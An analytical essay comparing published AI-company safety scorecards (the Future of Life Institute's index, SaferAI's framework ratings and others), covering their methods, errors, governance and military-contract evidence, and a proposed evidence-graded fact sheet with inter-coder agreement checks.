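| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
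| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The top three companies have kept the same order since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), when Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gained on Anthropic in the second half of 2025, and the gaps have changed little since. Lower-ranked companies' scores are less stable. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell to 0.47 within a year. Changes in the evidence or in the reviewers' judgement probably explain some of this, since it seems unlikely that the company became much safer and then much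 less safe.

**Safety Frameworks.** Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- even though reviewers criticised it in the same edition for weakening its promise to pause. They gave it credit for detailed definitions and thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. The grade seems to reflect how complete the framework is more than how firmly it binds the company. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, but reviewers raised their grades slightly because both companies have dedicated safety teams.

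Three of the four indicators in the **Governance and Accountability** domain concern whistleblowing. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. In its written summary, the institute discusses only whistleblowing and retaliation. OpenAI's C therefore probably reflects its treatment of staff more than its board's strong safety mandate.

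**Risk Assessment.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. OpenAI's grade had dropped, but it took the lead in this domain because Anthropic's also dropped, from a B. Reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for automated research and scheming. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute assessed. Such a trial compares how far people get in a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which is closer to the real danger than a model's score on a written test.

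Anthropic has the best grade for **Current Harms**, a B-, partly because of strong benchmark results. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than reviewers expected. Reviewers also marked companies down because of reports that users had made sexualised images of minors with Grok, lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

Military work also belongs to this domain, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. They liked its red line on domestic surveillance and disliked some of its military engagements. This focus is odd, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to put models on classified networks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and Anthropic was the one company the Pentagon was trying to remove.

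**Information Sharing.** Only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification, and xAI publishes some of its prompts. This domain also covers politics, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for its changing positions on state AI laws. One reviewer called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy".

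The **Existential Safety** domain covers whether a company could keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and it lowers every company's score. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. One reviewer judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Without this domain, Anthropic's overall score would be about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI would be back at a C+. Both companies' overall grades are therefore slightly too harsh for someone who thinks loss of control is a remote danger, but someone who thinks it is the main danger might find them too lenient, since good marks for transparency and privacy partly make up for the lack of a credible plan.

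Meta overtook xAI between the two editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth with a fuller framework, more testing and better disclosure, despite a lower grade for Current Harms. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, with its largest falls in governance (D to F) and Information Sharing (C to D). It lost credit partly because it didn't answer the institute's survey, which is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Its conduct may also have worsened, but reviewers have less to credit when a company discloses less, whether or not its conduct has changed.

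### SaferAI's scores for the written frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' frameworks with established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four dimensions, each of which makes up a quarter of the overall score:

- **Risk identification** covers how the company finds and describes possible dangers.
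- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- **Risk treatment** covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it.

Each criterion has a checklist and a weight. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. The higher marks are 75%, 90% and 100%. Vague wording lowers the mark, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". For example, Anthropic got 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% because they mention a similar role without describing it in detail, and the median company got 0%.

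An earlier SaferAI score sheet, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, shows how a mark feeds into the total. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks described in the research literature. It got only 10% on a second criterion, about whether a company justifies leaving some risks out. The two criteria have equal weight within a group, and the calculation runs as follows:

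1. The group's score is the average of 50% and 10%, which is 30%.
2. The group makes up 40% of risk identification, so it adds 12 percentage points to that dimension (30 × 0.4).
3. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total, so the group adds 3 points to Anthropic's overall score (12 × 0.25). Full marks on both criteria would have added 10.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI publishes the reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Companies that disagree with a score can therefore see where it came from, which they can't do with the institute's confidential grades.

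| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
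| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere came last with 8%. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

Anthropic's one-point lead depends on the governance dimension. On the other three dimensions, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%. On these scores, OpenAI's framework is the better one for readers who care most about a clear account of which dangers a company tracks and how much risk it accepts.

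SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, so a total of 34% is not as poor as it would be in an exam. The last row of the table is a better guide to what is feasible. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the combined score and the median is widest in governance, where companies could borrow long-established practices such as internal audit. Seven of the 12 scored 0% for internal audit. Setting a limit on acceptable risk seems to be harder, since every company scored below 25% for it.

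Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that a score of 100% in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own definitions use similar language, but its researchers read only the companies' frameworks. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results, though such lapses don't affect the scores.

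According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores in the table predate that update. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, so it does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also changed their frameworks since SaferAI gave them these scores. Of the five companies, only OpenAI still had the same framework in mid-2026.

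### Why the two rankings differ

The institute's index scores Google DeepMind well above Meta, at 2.01 to 1.32, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead by one point. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta set out concrete threat scenarios and made detailed promises to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind used more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind does better when a scorecard also counts safety research and model cards.

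The scorecards differ more on governance. SaferAI gives xAI 16% and Google DeepMind 12%, but the institute gives xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C-. SaferAI looked for named responsibilities in each company's framework, and xAI's includes "risk owners". The institute looked mostly at whistleblowing. Neither company has published a full whistleblower policy, but Google has disclosed some of its rules. Neither result shows which company's board would be more likely to stop a dangerous release.

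Agreement between the two scorecards is not fully independent evidence, because the institute took the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also gave it the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The institute's reviewers then did their own grading.

### Narrower comparisons

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that companies' policies tend to include, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and accountability arrangements. METR records which elements are present but doesn't score their quality, so an unconditional promise to halt and one that depends on what competitors do could both count as "conditions for halting". The list is useful for lawmakers who want to know what companies already accept.

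AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. That gap is much larger than in either of the main scorecards. Stein-Perlman last updated the project in September 2025, before Meta published its current framework. The Future of Life Institute uses the project's record of technical safety research in its Existential Safety domain.

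Two other projects compare what companies disclose. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, measures how much developers reveal about their models. In September 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a review of what companies had reported about their risk management under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme. The Future of Life Institute calls the review one of the first comparative views of companies' governance and risk management. A company can do well in either comparison by describing its practices fully, even if those practices are weak.

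A buyer cannot use any of these projects to determine whether a particular model is safe to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the institute's scores do not certify how individual models perform in production. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) comes closer to answering that question with the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, introduced on 1 December, which will probably be confused with the institute's index because the names are similar. It combines five evaluations of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of them tests whether the refusals hold when users try common tricks to get around them.

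None of these comparisons covers boards or government contracts in much depth. Only the Future of Life Institute has an indicator for sales to governments, and it includes military work but not the civilian agreements.

| Comparison | What it assesses | Form of result | Boards | Government contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of nine companies | Grades and scores | One indicator, on company structure | One indicator, on military use |
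| SaferAI's ratings | 12 written frameworks | Percentages | Only board oversight described in the framework | No |
| METR's common elements | What published safety policies contain | List without scores | Only oversight described in the policy | No |
| AI Lab Watch | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Percentages | Not a main subject | Not a main subject |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models | Scores | Not a main subject | Not a main subject |
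| OECD review | Companies' own reports on risk management | Written summary | Governance in general | Not a main subject |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models' responses to harmful and harmless requests | Scores | No | No |

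## What do the scorecards miss, and how could a comparison do better?

The AI Safety Index has indicators for company structure and military work, but neither carries much weight. If the indicators within each domain were weighted equally, these two together would make up about 6% of the overall score, half as much as whistleblowing.

Readers can't tell from the domain grades what reviewers thought of a company's board either. Google DeepMind's C- for governance could mean a weak structure with decent whistleblowing rules, or the reverse.

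### What the reviewers had to work with

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers several paragraphs on OpenAI's structure, but its whole entry for Google DeepMind is "For-profit company (part of Google)". Meta's entry is even shorter. The entries omit that Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote all the other shareholders of Google's parent company, and that Mark Zuckerberg can do so alone at Meta. OpenAI's entry mentions the Safety and Security Committee but omits its power to halt a release, which is probably the most important fact about the committee.

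The entry for Anthropic was out of date. It describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as having "five financially disinterested members", wording from Anthropic's 2023 *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. On 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, the trust almost certainly had three members. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining and that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. When Ben Bernanke joined on 9 July, a date given by Reuters, Anthropic named only three existing trustees: Cuéllar, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine.

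The same entry describes the trust's power over the board as still growing towards a majority, although in February the trust had gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. These mistakes may not have changed Anthropic's grade, but a reader who wants to know whether the trust could stand up to the founders needs the correct facts.

The evidence on military use is much fuller, at four pages. It shows that Mistral gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence, a far larger share than the Pentagon's prototype agreements could provide for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But it has errors. OpenAI's single $200 million prototype award appears twice, under June and July 2025. Google's $200 million award is missing from Google's entry and appears only under xAI.

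Reviewers then explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, so most of those four pages had no visible effect on the grades. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports a more useful criticism from Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering. She pointed out that Anthropic's red lines restrict uses, not outcomes. Amodei had said that any use of Claude in the strike on the school in Minab "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. A terrible mistake could therefore be within the rules. The same is true of OpenAI's published limits, which also concern uses.

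### Why a grade can mislead

Scorecards mostly assess what companies disclose, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. As a result, a company that admits a problem can fare worse than one that stays silent. OpenAI admitted that outside tests of GPT-5.5 had finished late, and the institute recommended that it assess such risks earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't answer the question and received no such recommendation, though their practice could be better or worse than OpenAI's.

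Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat a lack of evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance.

When companies disclose something, the institute usually has to take their word for it. Its evidence on safety incidents says that Alibaba Cloud ran a full emergency drill in the past year and has tested its ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. The stated source is the company survey, but Alibaba did not answer it, so the entry may belong to another company. Even if the entry is correctly placed, it is only a company's description of its own drills.

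Parent companies and affiliates cause a different problem. The jury finding that counted against Meta was that it misled consumers and endangered children on its platforms. Meta had tried to keep mentions of AI chatbots out of the trial. The finding is relevant to how Meta treats its users, but it's weak evidence about how the company tests its models. Looking only at Meta's own business can leave out too much. In May 2026 Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake, won a $500 million Pentagon contract, with a higher ceiling than any of the four prototype agreements.

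National differences affect the grades too. The governance domain is mostly about whistleblowing, and China has no legal framework for protecting people who report AI safety concerns. A Chinese company could still write its own policy, as some American ones have, so a low grade reflects partly the company's choices and partly its country's laws. Reviewers also had to decide for themselves how much weight to give a draft Chinese standard compared with an American company's voluntary promise. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan he wouldn't speculate about whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are rich and have been working on the problem longest.

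Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Mistral is partly right. One indicator covers preventing users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training a model further on new data), which is hard once anyone can download the weights. But the institute also counts open weights as deep access for outside safety researchers, which helps Mistral. Mistral also has no public safety framework, and its openness doesn't explain why.

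The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nine days after reviewers received their material, so the suspension appears in the index's introduction but not in the material used for grading. By December, Anthropic had a new share structure and OpenAI had identified its first Critical model. Changes to safety frameworks can be harder to spot than these events. Stelling and colleagues warn that, without change logs and reasons, outsiders struggle to distinguish sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to the frameworks.

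Finally, the institute itself campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators reflect its policy aims. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. If the indicators within the domain were weighted equally, these two would make up 3.3% of the overall score, compared with 1.9% for military use.

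People with strong views can still grade fairly, and it would be hard to find experts on AI risk who have no opinion about it. But because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether one or two strict reviewers are responsible for a company's result.

### Would other weights change the ranking?

The published scores are detailed enough to estimate a company's average without any one domain. Multiplying its overall score by six gives its total across the six domains, and subtracting one domain's score and dividing by five gives the average of the rest. The institute publishes domain results only as letters, so each subtracted score is a range. A C-, for example, is at least 1.7 but below 2.0.

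The table shows what happens to three low-ranked companies without the Current Harms domain.

| Company | Overall score | Total of six domains | Current Harms | Average of the other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5.28 | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 5.22 | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 3.90 | F (0 to 0.7) | 0.64 to 0.78 |

xAI would move from seventh place to fifth, ahead of both Chinese companies, if its Current Harms score was below about 0.3. The score would be that low if nearly all the reviewers gave it an F. xAI has a safety framework and the Chinese companies don't, but its chatbot produced sexualised images of minors, while the Chinese companies' models did fairly well on benchmarks. Which of the three is "safer" depends on how much each of these factors matters to the reader.

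Anthropic's first place is much more secure. OpenAI beats Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, where both companies got a C+, so OpenAI's lead there must be less than 0.4 points. If the other five domains kept equal weights, Risk Assessment would have to make up more than half of the total weight for OpenAI to come first.

SaferAI's agreement about the top two is weak confirmation because the two scorecards share evidence. If SaferAI's researchers misread a clause in Anthropic's policy, the mistake could affect both rankings. Agreement with AI Lab Watch is weak for a similar reason, since the institute extended that project's list of safety research. The list now has 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and none from xAI. Someone who collected new evidence and asked different questions would provide a better check.

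### Do companies keep their promises?

A good score for written commitments means little if companies ignore them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight promises that 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. It divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A promise about research on risks to society, for instance, became four questions about whether the company empowers its safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

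OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Six of the 16 companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they took the top six places with at least 60% each. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta, scored zero.

The scores are a better measure of how well companies document their work than of how many promises they kept. A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Apple had been a signatory for only about five months when the evidence period ended. Some other signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to guard model weights didn't suit them.

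Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, six months after making commitments, on what they have done about each one. Such a report would suit the "morally binding" White House pledge of September 2026.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.AI and Z.ai.

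A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes voluntary commitments as self-referential, because developers define safety, evaluate themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Google DeepMind's original pledge allowed an alternative to pausing, and Anthropic replaced its commitment openly, so Tegmark slightly overstated the case when he told Krishan that the companies had "all broken promises now". But a promise means little if a company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. A good comparison would record how often each company changed its commitments as well as whether it followed them.

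### How the index's authors respond

The institute acknowledges many of these problems, including its reliance on public information, its inability to verify companies' claims and the difficulty of measuring safety culture. It also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It calls benchmark results "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture" and intends to cover more kinds of harm.

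The scorecard's defence is mainly practical. It includes only indicators for which meaningful differences between companies could be found, so it leaves out important practices that they keep secret. The military indicator was applied unevenly, but this is forgivable in a first attempt. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that more than half of them had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. Taking part shows that companies care about their grades, but it's only weak evidence that they have changed what they do.

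Stelling and colleagues give another reason to publish comparisons. When one company commits to a safeguard, the others have a harder time arguing that it is impractical. This works best for specific measures, such as appointing a risk officer, because competitors can't tell from an overall grade of C what to copy.

### A sheet of facts

A comparison of boards and contracts could avoid some of these problems by recording facts instead of grades. It needs a fixed list of questions that two careful people could answer from the same documents. Each answer should have a date and an evidence grade:

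- **A:** Outsiders can read the relevant text, at least in part, or a court has described it.
- **B:** The company or a public authority has described the fact in an official statement, filing or record.
- **C:** The answer depends on press reports, an outside assessor's findings or inference.

"Unknown" is a valid answer, with the date of the last check but no grade. Grades would help with the institute's military evidence. The institute warns that its entries "differ in evidentiary strength" and marks some allegations as disputed, but it doesn't grade each entry.

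The questions must also specify which company they are about. In the table, "chief executive" means the head of the controlling company, so Google DeepMind's is Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, not Demis Hassabis.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects most of the directors? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, though one seat needs a committee's consent (Nov 2026, B) | The OpenAI Foundation (Oct 2025, B) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin (2025, B) | Elon Musk (2026, B) |
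| Who can block a release against the chief executive's wishes? | The board, and sometimes the trust (July 2026, A) | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (Oct 2025, B) | Alphabet's board, with no other body named (Apr 2026, C) | SpaceX's board, which Musk controls (2026, C) |
| Has anyone used that power? | Unknown (Dec 2026) | Unknown (Dec 2026) | Unknown (Dec 2026) | Unknown (Dec 2026) |
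| When do its own rules require it to stop? | In two situations that depend on competitors (July 2026, A) | When a model is Critical and adequate safeguards are not yet specified (Apr 2025, A) | When an unnamed "governance function" finds the risk of a release unacceptable (Apr 2026, A) | No firm rule found (June 2026, C) |
| Which outsiders tested its flagship model before release? | The UK AI Security Institute (June 2026, B) | US and UK government institutes and five other organisations (June 2026, B) | Three paid firms (June 2026, B) | Unknown (June 2026) |
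| How much had the Pentagon committed under the 2025 prototype agreement? | About $2 million (Aug 2025, B) | About $2 million (Mar 2026, B) | About $2 million (Aug 2025, B) | About $2 million (Aug 2025, B) |
| Is the contract text for classified work public? | No, but a court has described two of the limits (Aug 2026, A) | In part (Sept 2026, A) | No (Sept 2026, C) | No (Sept 2026, C) |
| Which lawful military uses can it refuse? | Two, under terms that the Pentagon later rejected (Aug 2026, A) | Some, but the extent is unclear (Mar 2026, A) | None, according to an unconfirmed report (2026, C) | Unknown (Dec 2026) |

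Six of the 32 answers are unknown. Four of those are in the same row, because the public record doesn't show whether anyone at these companies has ever used formal authority to stop a release the chief executive wanted. That is arguably the most important question about a safety board, and none of the scorecards' letter grades show that the answer is missing.

xAI has three unknown answers and three with a C. It may have good arrangements that it hasn't disclosed, so the sheet doesn't establish that it's badly governed in these respects. Google has good evidence on who elects its directors but poor evidence on its classified work. The dates are useful too. The answer about when OpenAI must stop comes from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, so a reader should look for a newer version before relying on it.

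Some answers still call for judgement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares release decisions with the chief executive, so people might disagree about whether to list the officer among those who can block a release.

### Checking whether two people agree

Two people, usually called coders, should therefore fill in the sheet separately from the same documents and then compare their answers. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria when their scorers disagreed. Outsiders can't measure agreement among the institute's reviewers. At SaferAI, colleagues check finished scores, which catches some errors but doesn't show whether two people would independently reach the same result.

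The percentage of matching answers is a misleading measure of agreement, because some answers will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the coders turn the eight questions into yes-or-no form and answer them for five companies, giving 40 answers each. They agree on 32, or 80%. If each coder answers "yes" half the time, they would both answer "yes" by chance 25% of the time and both answer "no" another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved, which here is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%.

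The same 80% agreement would be much less impressive if nearly every answer were "yes". If both coders said "yes" 90% of the time, they would agree by chance in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa would be about −0.1, slightly worse than chance. A sheet that gives every company the same answer may look reliable even though nobody has really tested it.

A kappa of 0.6 is acceptable for a first attempt, but with only 40 answers it is imprecise, and its rough 95% confidence interval is 0.35 to 0.85. The eight disagreements are more useful than the kappa. If most of them concern who can block a release, the coders should rewrite that question, perhaps by asking separately about officers, committees and boards. They should then test the new wording on companies they haven't coded yet, so that they don't just repeat the answers they already agreed on.

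Agreement between coders doesn't prove that their answers are right. Two coders who both relied on the institute's evidence would have agreed that Anthropic had five trustees in June 2026.

### Should the answers add up to a score?

A single number has good arguments in its favor beyond its convenience for journalists. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A number also makes it easier to follow a company over several years. If the people who collect the facts don't combine them into a score, others will, probably with less care and without stating their weights.

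But a total score needs a rule for unknown answers, and every simple rule is unfair to someone. Suppose one company has four good answers and four bad ones, while another has two good answers and six unknown ones. If unknown answers count as bad, the first company scores 50% and the second 25%. If unknown answers are left out, the first still scores 50% but the second scores 100%, and the best strategy for any company is to disclose as little as possible.

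People also disagree about which answers are good. Someone worried about surveillance would give a developer points for being able to refuse lawful military uses, while someone who thinks elected governments should make those decisions would take points away. A larger government contract might bring more public control, or it might make officials less willing to find fault with the model. Anyone who adds up the answers has to take a side in these political disputes first, and the resulting percentage doesn't show which side they took.

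A single score is harder to defend for boards and government contracts than for safety tests, where nearly everyone agrees that more thorough testing is better. A publisher who needs a number could let readers set their own weights, and could show each company's score as a range, from the score with all its unknown answers counted as bad to the score with all of them counted as good. In the example, the first company would get 50% and the second would get a range of 25% to 100%, which it could narrow only by answering more questions.
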